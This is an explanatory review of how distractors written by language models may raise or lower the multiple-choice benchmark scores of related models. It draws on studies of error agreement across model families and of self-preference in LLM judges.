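# Self-preference and same-family distractors in multiple-choice evaluations of language models

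## What a distractor does, and why models now write them

A same-family distractor is a wrong answer option in a multiple-choice test, written by a language model related to the one taking the test. Benchmark developers now often have one model write the wrong answers for tests that other models take. If wrong answers written by a related model are easier or harder to reject, the scores of a whole model family shift for a reason that has little to do with what those models know.

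### The parts of an item

Take this invented item:

Which planet takes the longest to turn once on its axis?

A. Mercury
B. Venus
C. Mars
D. Neptune

The stem is the question without its options. The key is the option marked as correct, here Venus, which takes about 243 Earth days to rotate once. The other options are distractors, which are marked as wrong but meant to be plausible. Mercury is a good distractor because it also rotates slowly, in about 59 Earth days. The time from one sunrise to the next is longer on Mercury (176 Earth days) than on Venus (117), so someone who half-remembers a fact about long days can easily choose it. Neptune has the longest year, so people who confuse rotating with orbiting are likely to choose it. Mars is the weakest distractor because its day is much like Earth's.

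The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the test-taker's answer matches the key. For a test of N items, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write it as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the key of item $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the answer the evaluator reads from the model's output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing averages 25% on four-option items and 10% on ten-option items. This is the chance level, and a raw score means little without it: 30% is close to guesswork with four options but three times chance with ten.

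### How distractors set the difficulty

If the distractors Mercury, Mars and Neptune were replaced with a violin, Lisbon and copper, the item would no longer require any knowledge of rotation, only the knowledge that Venus is a planet. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) gives a real example of two such sets of distractors for a question from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The question is which European country first abolished capital punishment, and the key is Norway. Picking answers at random from other questions produced the distractors "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", while a Llama model, one of Meta's open models, produced Germany, Italy and Poland.

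Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, measured how much models' accuracy depends on the distractors. They kept the stems and keys of existing tests, replaced every distractor with the name of an unrelated city, and gave the items to three small models. On 1,000 items from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. In 21 of the 30 remaining failures they reviewed, a city name happened to be a defensible or plausible answer, usually because the stem contained "not" or "except". So nearly all the errors on the original MMLU items depended on the original distractors. The options can also help models identify the answer without the question. With the stem blanked out and the original options in place, the same models still scored 32.5% on MMLU, above the 25% expected from guessing.

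Distractors range from absurd to tempting. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, fine-tuned a Llama model to write distractors and used it to replace the ones in MMLU. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, but the order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99). This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole but less so about any one family, because the correlation could be that high even if a handful of related models had an advantage of a few points.

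Adding options is another, riskier way to raise the difficulty. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more from other questions in the same subject. On 981 shared stems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dropped from 93.7% to 83.1%. The lower chance level explains almost none of this drop. Bayram also reports a guess-adjusted score, $(a - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$ for accuracy $a$ and $k$ options, which sets pure guessing to zero and still falls from 92.1% to 81.2%. The model got 115 questions right with five options but wrong with ten, and on 102 of them it chose a borrowed option.

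But some of the borrowed options may well have been right. The drop was 24.4 points on stems flagged as negative ("which of these is not...") and only 5.9 elsewhere, as one would expect if an option that was wrong for its old question became correct for the new one. The order of the options also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the borrowed options. An option marked wrong that is actually correct is called a false distractor. The planet item would have one if its stem asked which planet has the longest day, because Mercury would be correct on an ordinary reading.

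Song and Park cite a rule of thumb from educational testing that a distractor should attract at least about 5% of test-takers, except on items so easy that over 90% get them right. By this rule, a distractor's quality depends on who takes the test. Hangya and colleagues found a hint of the same dependence in language models. They checked how well eight models' multiple-choice scores tracked their scores on the original open questions during training. Random and plausible distractors did about equally well overall, but random ones worked better for the smaller models and plausible ones slightly better for the larger. A distractor that is hard for one model to reject may be easy for another, and a difference in size is only one possible reason.

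### Two ways of reading an answer

An evaluator can read a model's answer from probabilities, without having the model write anything. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. If B gets 0.6 and A gets 0.3, the model's answer is B, Venus. Hangya and colleagues used a variant that compares the probability of each option's full wording, adjusted for length, so the result depends directly on the probability the model gives to the distractor's phrasing.

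The alternative is to have the model write a response, which may be only a letter or may begin with reasoning, known as chain-of-thought. Software then extracts the letter by searching for a pattern such as "The answer is B" or by passing the text to a second model trained to do this.

These methods do not always agree. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU. When the models reasoned first, pattern search gave an average accuracy of 57.6% and a trained extractor gave 60.3% on the same responses. Letter probabilities closely matched human readings of the models' written answers when the prompt demanded a fixed format (94.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect), but agreement fell to 74.7 when models could answer freely. The letter-probability method does not work at all for a model that reasons before choosing. A gap of two or three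 points between a relative of the generator and an unrelated model therefore means little unless the evaluator extracted both models' answers in the same way.

### Why builders turn to models

Writing a good distractor takes someone who knows the subject and can foresee how people get it wrong. This work is slow and expensive, and a benchmark may need tens of thousands of distractors, while a model produces three in seconds.

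Much of the demand comes from open questions, which are easy to write but hard to grade. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) report that word-matching rules credited OpenAI's GPT-4o with 32% on a set of questions about images, where human correction gave 88%. Grading by a model was much more accurate but unstable, with two versions of GPT-4o giving scores 6% apart on another test. To avoid these problems, they built AutoConverter, a system in which GPT-4o writes distractors for an existing question and answer, and used it to turn 20 datasets into 9,018 multiple-choice items. Conversion also saves computing time. For Hangya and colleagues, one run of TriviaQA took about 31 minutes with written answers and a little over two minutes as multiple choice.

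Saturation is another motive. Once every strong model scores near the ceiling, a test no longer separates them, and harder distractors take less work to produce than new questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, used GPT-4-Turbo to help expand MMLU's four options to ten, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds still more options to that test on the same principle. But adding options doesn't automatically improve a test. Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, count implausible distractors and multiple correct answers among the flaws that degrade multiple-choice tests.

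A basic prompt for distractors for the planet item might read "Question: Which planet takes the longest to turn once on its axis? Correct answer: Venus. Write three plausible but incorrect answers." The prompts in use are not much longer. Wang and colleagues asked for "six additional plausible but incorrect options" and included one worked example. Hangya and colleagues gave the question and the correct answer, asked for three incorrect answers, and added five examples. Neither prompt specifies who will take the test or which mistakes the options should catch, so what counts as plausible depends largely on the model that writes them.

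Such prompts can also produce rather easy distractors. On MMMU, a test that combines images and text, Zhang and colleagues found that four models averaged 41.8% with the original human distractors and 46.0% with distractors from a simple prompt. AutoConverter, which has separate steps for proposing different types of error, reviewing them and repairing doubtful ones, lowered the average to 40.7%.

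### Generators, families and homologous distractors

The generator is the model that wrote the distractors or the whole item, and the test-taker is the model being evaluated. A test-taker can also influence the items without writing them. In Bayram's benchmark, a Gemma model from Google wrote nothing but selected which borrowed options to add, then later took the test. Bayram discloses this and notes that, without trying other models as selectors, nobody can tell whether it helped or hurt Gemma's score.

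A model family is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or a line of training. A distractor is homologous, or same-family, if the model that wrote it belongs to the test-taker's family. "Homologous" comes from biology, where it describes features with a common ancestry, and is not a settled term for distractors. Whether an option is homologous depends on which model takes the test. If a Llama model wrote "Mercury" for the planet item, that option is homologous for a Llama test-taker but not for one from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

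Researchers define a model family in different ways. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, groups models by developer, such as Google or OpenAI. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) groups them by model line, so Llama, Qwen, Phi, Gemma and Falcon are separate families. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of models that grade text, counts two graders as one family because they share a LLaMA base.

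How a study defines "family" determines which distractors count as homologous. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, and Wang and colleagues list them separately while noting that the two share research and technology. MAmmoTH2, also in their study, comes from a group called TIGER Lab but is a further-trained version of Mistral AI's Mixtral, so the two are related by base model but not by developer. Byun and Choi's generator raises the same difficulty, since a university team trained it from Llama and then used it to test Llama models, among others. Any result about "the same family" should therefore be reported with the study's definition.

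### A problem with two directions

A model may find wrong answers easier to reject if a model from the same family wrote them. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, which tests how models interpret videos of young children. A Qwen model wrote distractors for the test, so they checked whether other Qwen models tended to avoid those options, and did not see that pattern.

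The opposite is just as conceivable, because related models may share misconceptions, and a wrong answer that looks plausible to the generator would then look plausible to its relatives too. *M-GATE* raises a similar concern about item selection. Models from five developers served on the panel used to build the test, and if related models share grammatical blind spots, the selection could lower the scores of the panel models' relatives. *PolicyLLM* (2026), which uses models to write questions about public policy, checks for familiarity bias, its term for a model's tendency to favour its own patterns of writing. This resembles self-preference, the tendency of models that act as judges to overrate their own output. In a test where the generator wrote only the distractors, familiarity bias would lower its relatives' scores.

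The family effect is how much sharing a family with the generator changes a test-taker's accuracy, after adjusting for the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of that generator's distractors. The effect is called an advantage if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) uses the same sign convention for a cruder measure, the mean accuracy of the generator's family minus the mean accuracy of all other models.

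The allowance for difficulty matters because many distractors tempt models from every family. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found that every family leaned towards the distractors when all three were better known than the key. When a Llama model chooses a famous wrong answer written by a Llama generator, a Qwen model might have chosen it too.

Two other problems can distort the same scores even when the generator and test-taker are unrelated. Option-order bias is a model's tendency to favour a particular position or letter regardless of the option's content. *ABCD* (2026) counters this by giving all options the same label and having models write out their answers in full. Contamination occurs when the test items were in the test-taker's training data, so it can recall the correct answers.

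## How a shared origin can raise or lower a score

Belonging to the same model family as the generator changes a test-taker's score only if it makes the distractors more or less attractive relative to the key. A formula expresses this exactly and gives the expected change in score.

### A simple model of choosing

Give every option a number $u$ for its pull on a particular test-taker. The higher the number, the more likely the test-taker is to choose that option. The probability of choosing the key is

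$$P(\text{key}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{key}}}}{e^{u_{\text{key}}} + \sum_{j} e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the distractors. Language models use the same formula to turn internal scores into probabilities, so when an evaluator reads answers from letter probabilities, the pulls are the model's scores for the letters. The evaluator normally takes the most probable letter instead of drawing one at random, so it makes sense to think of $P(\text{key})$ as the share of similar items that the test-taker gets right.

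Suppose the key has a pull of 1 and three distractors each have a pull of 0 on a model unrelated to the generator. The table compares this model with two possible relatives of the generator that are equally able, meaning that the key also has a pull of 1 on them.

| Test-taker | Key | Each distractor | P(key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the generator | 1 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Relative that finds the distractors tempting | 1 | 0.5 | 35.5% |
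| Relative that finds them easy to reject | 1 | −0.5 | 59.9% |

A shift of half a unit produces a family effect of about 12 points in either direction. The same shift has a much smaller effect when scores are near 100%. If the key's pull is 4, the unrelated model scores 94.8%, the relative more likely to choose the distractors scores 91.7%, and the relative less likely to choose them scores 96.8%. Strong models on an easy test can therefore show a family effect of only two or three points even though the shift is as large as in the table.

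One very convincing distractor lowers the score more than three mildly tempting ones. Three distractors at 0.5 bring it down to 35.5%, while one at 1.5 and two at 0 bring it down to 29.5%. Large effects on individual items can also cancel out in the average. If a related model finds the distractors tempting on half the items and easy to reject on the other half, it averages 47.7%, almost exactly the unrelated model's score.

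A model's choice depends only on the differences between the options' pulls on it. Lowering every distractor's pull by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the key's by 0.5, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a model from the same family as the one that wrote the options rejects the distractors or recognises the key. This is a serious problem when one model wrote the key and the distractors.

The formula unrealistically treats an option's pull as the same regardless of the other options. In a real item, a long, careful sentence may stand out simply because the other three are short.

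### Why relatives might score lower

Shared misconceptions are the most obvious cause of a penalty. Related models learn from much of the same text, and many start from the same base model, so a Llama generator and its relatives might all wrongly identify Mercury as the planet that rotates most slowly.

This explanation is easy to test by asking the question without options. Models from the generator's family should answer "Mercury" more often than equally able models from other families. The penalty should also remain when the option is reworded, because a misconception concerns an option's content, not its phrasing. If either prediction fails, something else is causing the penalty. One reason for doubt is that the prompt usually gives the generator the correct answer. The generator may then write down mistakes that people commonly make, which could mislead models of every family equally.

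A shared origin can also lower a model's score without any false belief. A generator asked for plausible wrong answers may produce the answers it ranks highest after the correct one. Another model from the same family that ranks answers similarly would also rank these distractors highly, and would often choose one when unsure.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, provide some support for this. To correct models' overconfidence, they needed wrong answers that a model would rate as likely to be true. As a stand-in, they used the answers the model was most likely to generate. They had the small model Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, then asked it separately whether each candidate was correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

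One question was what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights* (the correct answer is a machine gun). Qwen's confidence was 1.00 for "A bomb", 1.00 for "A stash of drugs" and 0.99 for "A jar of pickles", but only 0.01 for "A pair of binoculars". After a discount for overlapping answers, its confidences added up to 5.91, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers cannot add up to more than 1. Across the whole set, these totals tended to be higher on questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly, which is where the penalty should fall if this explanation is right.

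But the same experiment shows that a model does not always endorse the answer it is most likely to write. Qwen's most likely answer was also the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The prompt also asked for answers, not deliberately wrong ones, and the experiment compared Qwen only with itself, not with other models from its family or outside it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that an unsure model's distractors may look implausible to a model that knows the subject. Distractors from a small model might therefore have no effect on the score of a much larger model in the same family.

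If models score lower on same-family distractors because those distractors resemble the family's own answers, the penalty should grow with the probability that the generator (the model that wrote the distractors) assigns to each one as an answer. The penalty should also disappear on questions that models in the family reliably answer correctly without options. It would be evidence against this explanation if equally accurate models from other families chose the generator's most probable wrong answers just as often.

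### Why relatives might score higher

A model told to write something false may do it out of habit, perhaps by changing one detail of a true statement or adding a word like "always". Another model from the same family with the same habits could treat these as signs of a wrong answer. This is plausible because models that act as judges can sometimes recognise their own output.

The best evidence that a shared origin can raise a score comes from questions with no true answer. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models from four families wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 college subjects, then answered their own and one another's. Because the concepts don't exist, the answer key is whichever option the writer marked as correct. On questions written directly, the models matched the key 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and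 most of the best answerers for a given writer were the writer itself or members of its family. When the writer first composed a paragraph about the concept and based the question on that, the average rose to 86% and the answering models differed less.

Zhou and colleagues tested simple explanations and found none sufficient. Choosing the option whose wording was most predictable to a model answered only about a third of the direct questions correctly. On the questions based on a paragraph, the key was often the longest option, but length did not account for the scores either. So models do pick up something about how other models build an item, but it isn't clear that they get it from the distractors, because the model that wrote those also wrote the stem and the key. A model from the same family might recognise the kind of answer that family would mark as correct and ignore the other three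 options.

The advantage also does not appear on every machine-written test. On the tests examined in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, models from the generator's own family scored 0.53 points lower than other models when the generator was a GPT model, 0.24 points lower when it was a Gemini model, and 2.00 points higher when it was a Claude model. These differences are not adjusted for the models' ability.

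If models can detect text that a model from their own family wrote to be wrong, they should avoid it even when they don't know the answer, and their errors should fall more often on distractors from another source. Huynh and colleagues checked this using a type of question in their video test that has two distractors written by a Qwen model and one written by a human expert. The 17 models tested gave 7,645 wrong answers to these questions. Qwen models chose the human-written distractor in 21.0% of their errors, and the other models chose it in 22.9% of theirs. An even spread across the three distractors would give 33.3%.

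Both Qwen models and the others were more likely to choose a machine-written option than a human-written one, and the difference was slightly larger for Qwen models. In the choice model, each Qwen option had a pull about 0.52 above the human option for the other models and about 0.63 above it for Qwen models. The gap of 0.11 points towards a penalty, but it is only about a fifth of the shift in the table and has no reported margin of error. It is evidence against avoidance in this one test, but it is too small to establish that Qwen models prefer Qwen options.

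The other possible advantage comes from a contrast in style. A benchmark converted from open questions often has keys written by people and distractors written by a model. If the key is terse and the three distractors are smooth and evenly phrased, a test-taker can pick the odd one out without knowing the answer. Any capable model might do this, so the contrast raises scores in general. Models from the generator's family gain an extra advantage only if they are better at spotting the generator's style.

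Song and Park blanked out the question stems and found that models can beat random guessing from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) confirms this. Neither result shows that the models rely on style. They may also use how well documented each option is. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write new distractors for four sets of science questions. They then retrieved the Wikipedia passages closest to each item's combined options and determined which option most of the passages resembled.

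Always choosing that option, without reading the question, scored 0.9 to 9.0 points above guessing on the original human-written sets. With distractors from Qwen models, this strategy beat guessing in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 14.0 points. With distractors from Google's Gemma 4 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it did worse than guessing in six of eight cases and beat it by at most 1.2 points in the others. Distractors from different generators therefore contain different clues, even when the generators get the same instruction. These scores are calculated from the options alone, so they do not show that any test-taker uses the clue or that Qwen models use it more than others.

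If style gives models from the generator's family an advantage, that advantage should disappear when the generator rewrites the correct answer in its own words, or when a third model rewrites all four options. When only the options are shown, without the question, these models should also beat guessing by more than equally able models from other families do.

### How often models make the same mistake

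Both explanations for a penalty assume that related models tend to choose the same wrong answers. The largest body of evidence on this concerns error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the agreement was associated with a shared company, a shared base architecture and the accuracy of the two models.

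| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Expected if errors were random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Added by same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by same architecture | 0.076 | not available |

Models with a shared origin are more likely to make the same mistakes, though unrelated models often do too. In a typical Hugging Face pair from different companies and with different architectures, the two models chose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong, three times the chance rate. The figure was about 54% for pairs that shared both company and architecture. On HELM, company made hardly any difference, with 60% agreement for pairs from different companies and 62% for pairs from the same one.

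Accuracy also mattered. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an error agreement about 0.14 higher than an average pair, roughly six times the increase associated with a shared company. On Hugging Face, the increase for accuracy was 0.05, slightly less than for a shared company. Accurate models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that models are converging.

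More recent work also finds that models from different families make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed an item chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models failed on the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates, with no answer options, and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.41 to 0.83 across four data sets, with no distinguishable difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

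Part of a distractor's pull therefore affects all models. Suppose a generator writes options whose pull is 0.4 on outsiders and 0.5 on relatives. The outsiders score 37.8% and the relatives 35.5%, while both would score 47.5% on neutral distractors. The relatives have lost 12 points, but only 2.3 of those points are a family effect. The other 9.7 come from the difficulty of that generator's distractors for all models.

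Family labels can also miss close connections between models. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If models like these have an undisclosed common origin, a comparison by developer wrongly treats them as unrelated.

### Why shared errors do not prove a penalty

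The leaderboard data can't show whether shared errors make a model's distractors more likely to mislead its relatives. Every model there faced the same fixed options, and the analysis did not account for who wrote them. Shared errors would lead to a penalty only if the generator wrote the particular wrong answers that its family shares, and if those answers made relatives lose marks that equally able models from other families keep.

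Error agreement can rise without lowering scores, because a model that would have got an item wrong anyway loses no marks by choosing the distractor its family prefers. For example, the unrelated model in the first table has a pull of 1 for the key and 0 for each distractor. If the distractors' pulls change to 0.69, −0.69 and −0.69, accuracy stays at 47.5%, but two-thirds of the errors now fall on one distractor. Two independent models with these pulls would choose the same distractor on half of the items they both get wrong, up from a third.

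Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how little agreement can matter in practice. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Fifteen open models from five families judged the same true and false claims, and a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases within families and 8.9% across them, and another type of classifier reversed the order (8.4% and 8.9%). For two models that each err 10% of the time, the formula gives a shared-error rate of 4.2% at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. True-or-false claims are not multiple-choice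 items, but the distinction between error rates and correlation applies to both. A family effect is a change in a test-taker's own error rate, while error agreement is closer to the correlation, $\rho$.

Models can also agree because of the questions. If one distractor is much more tempting than the others, unrelated models will converge on it, so comparing their agreement with random choice is misleading. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly across the distractors. They replaced that baseline with one based on the questions. For each pair among their 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match.

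Suppose the other models gave ten wrong answers to the planet item, eight of them Mercury, one Mars and one Neptune. The probability that two of these answers match is (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or 62%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly across the three options. Two Llama models that agreed 60% of the time on such items would seem strongly related against the usual 33% baseline, but they would be agreeing about as often as the other models do.

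Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer because the test is faulty. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro clustered partly by company. But on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 chose the same "wrong" option, and for six of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Option-order bias can also make models agree. When Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, followed the option letter rather than the question. That pattern depended on a single small Llama model. Neither kind of agreement is evidence of how tempting a distractor's content is.

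### Do related models write the same distractors?

Zotos and colleagues provide direct evidence of what generators write, which the leaderboards leave out. They used five generators: three Qwen models of different sizes, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. Each received the stem, the key and a request for a given number of good distractors. Three of the four question sets came from private university exams, so the models are unlikely to have seen the original options. The researchers measured the average share of distractors that were identical between two sources.

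The models' distractors resembled one another more than they resembled the human-written ones, and the Qwen models' distractors were the most alike. Zotos and colleagues think this is probably because the Qwen models were trained on the same data. Overlap was highest on SciQ, a public set of school-level science questions, perhaps because those questions have fewer reasonable wrong answers.

This supports one part of the case for a penalty. A Qwen model taking a test with Qwen-written distractors often faces wrong answers that it would have proposed itself. But it would not necessarily choose them as correct, particularly if the prompt used to generate the distractors included the correct answer.

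Tieman and Markou found a loose connection between how models write and which answers they choose. They measured the similarity of two models' free-text responses to 100 open-ended prompts by checking how much better the responses compressed together than separately, and removed what length and character frequencies alone would explain. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and the responses were ordinary chat answers, not distractors.

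The overlap between families also limits how large a family effect can be. If Gemma and Qwen both write "Mercury" for the planet item, the option is the same string either way, so its origin cannot affect a Qwen test-taker's answer. Replacing one generator with another changes only the options on which they differ, so any difference in results between the two versions of the test must come from those options.

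## What studies of models as judges show

Developers often have one language model rate the answers of others, because human raters are slow and expensive. Researchers have studied self-preference, the tendency of such judges to overrate their own answers, far more than same-family distractors. The two main explanations for self-preference are that judges recognise their own text, or that they give higher ratings to text they find predictable. In a multiple-choice test, these two mechanisms would have opposite effects on a model's score.

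### Measuring a judge's bias

In a pairwise test, the judge reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one of them its own, and picks the better one. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers usually ask twice, with the order swapped. In a scoring test, the judge reads one answer at a time and scores it, for example from one to five. Either way, researchers can count how often the judge ranks its own answer above another model's. This raw win rate is misleading, because a model that writes better answers should win more often.

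One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the bias of the model that wrote it is

$$\text{bias} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that model gave the answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the other seven judges. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did.

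Claude Opus 5 put its own answer ahead in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in only 18.8%. These win rates are a misleading measure of bias because the other judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, and Qwen ranked its own 0.32 positions higher. Opus could hardly have shown a larger bias, since the others already placed its answers second on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 positions, despite a lower win rate than Opus.

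The same problem distorts comparisons between model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge rated answers from other models in its own family and from models in other families, but never its own. The table shows the share of votes each family received, with a tie counting as half a vote.

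| Family | Votes from its own family's judge | Votes from the other judges | Naive bias (points) | Corrected bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The naive bias is how much more a judge supports its own family than the other three families. It mostly reflects how good each family's answers are, so it makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi neutral. The corrected bias compares different judges' votes on the same answers. It averages 6.7 points and is equal for Qwen and Yi.

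Outside judges can be wrong, so a judge that ranks its own answer higher than they do may be right. Other studies therefore compare the judge's verdicts with human votes, with answers that software can check, or, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), with reference ratings that the studies treat as correct.

### Do judges recognise their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) introduced the idea that recognition causes self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two data sets, then compared their own summaries, one pair at a time, with those of other models and people. All three tended to prefer their own. They could not all be right, because for each pair of models, the two judges' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%.

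In a separate prompt, the models had to pick out the summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where chance is 50%, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with accuracy.

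They also trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length and the number of vowels, and those models' results fell on the same line. Judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old ones was 46%, slightly below an even split, so the fine-tuned models had not simply become better writers.

Self-recognition and self-preference are correlated, but as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that one causes the other. Both tasks asked for a choice between two summaries, so training a model to pick its own summary in one task may have made it more likely to do so in the other. The judges' choices were also unstable, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

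Self-recognition has been hard to reproduce. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text did about as well as chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues, in which models trying to identify their own answer picked the one they thought best. If models generally do this, self-recognition and self-preference would be linked because both tasks measure the same judgement of quality.

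### Do judges favour predictable text?

The rival explanation does not require recognition. A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, and perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to that model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given everything before it. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 1/4, it is 4. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it, because it wrote them by choosing likely tokens. A judge that likes predictable text would therefore favour its own answers without knowing they were its own.

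Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with human votes on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference of the eight. Three judges had negative scores, meaning they agreed with people less often when people preferred the judge's own reply.

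Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Most of the open models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written it. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across families. On average, judges gave the tokens in answers from their own family about twice the probability they gave those in other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference in probability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This drop doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because related models may share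 standards for a good answer, which would make their answers both more predictable and rated more highly.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations with judges that checked outputs against lists of requirements. They measured bias by how many times more often a judge wrongly passed its own failures than those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tasks, nine open models still had a ratio of 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its own output as its own and 0.72 when it did not.

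This favours recognition over perplexity as an explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A judge may label a program as its own because it rates the program as correct, as in Davidson's experiment. On medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.01 for outputs that the judges identified as their own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each picked 20 items from the same list of 200 ready-made story elements, then scored all the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. After adjustments for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was close to zero, at 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything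 similar scores. With them included, self-preference was 0.18 points.

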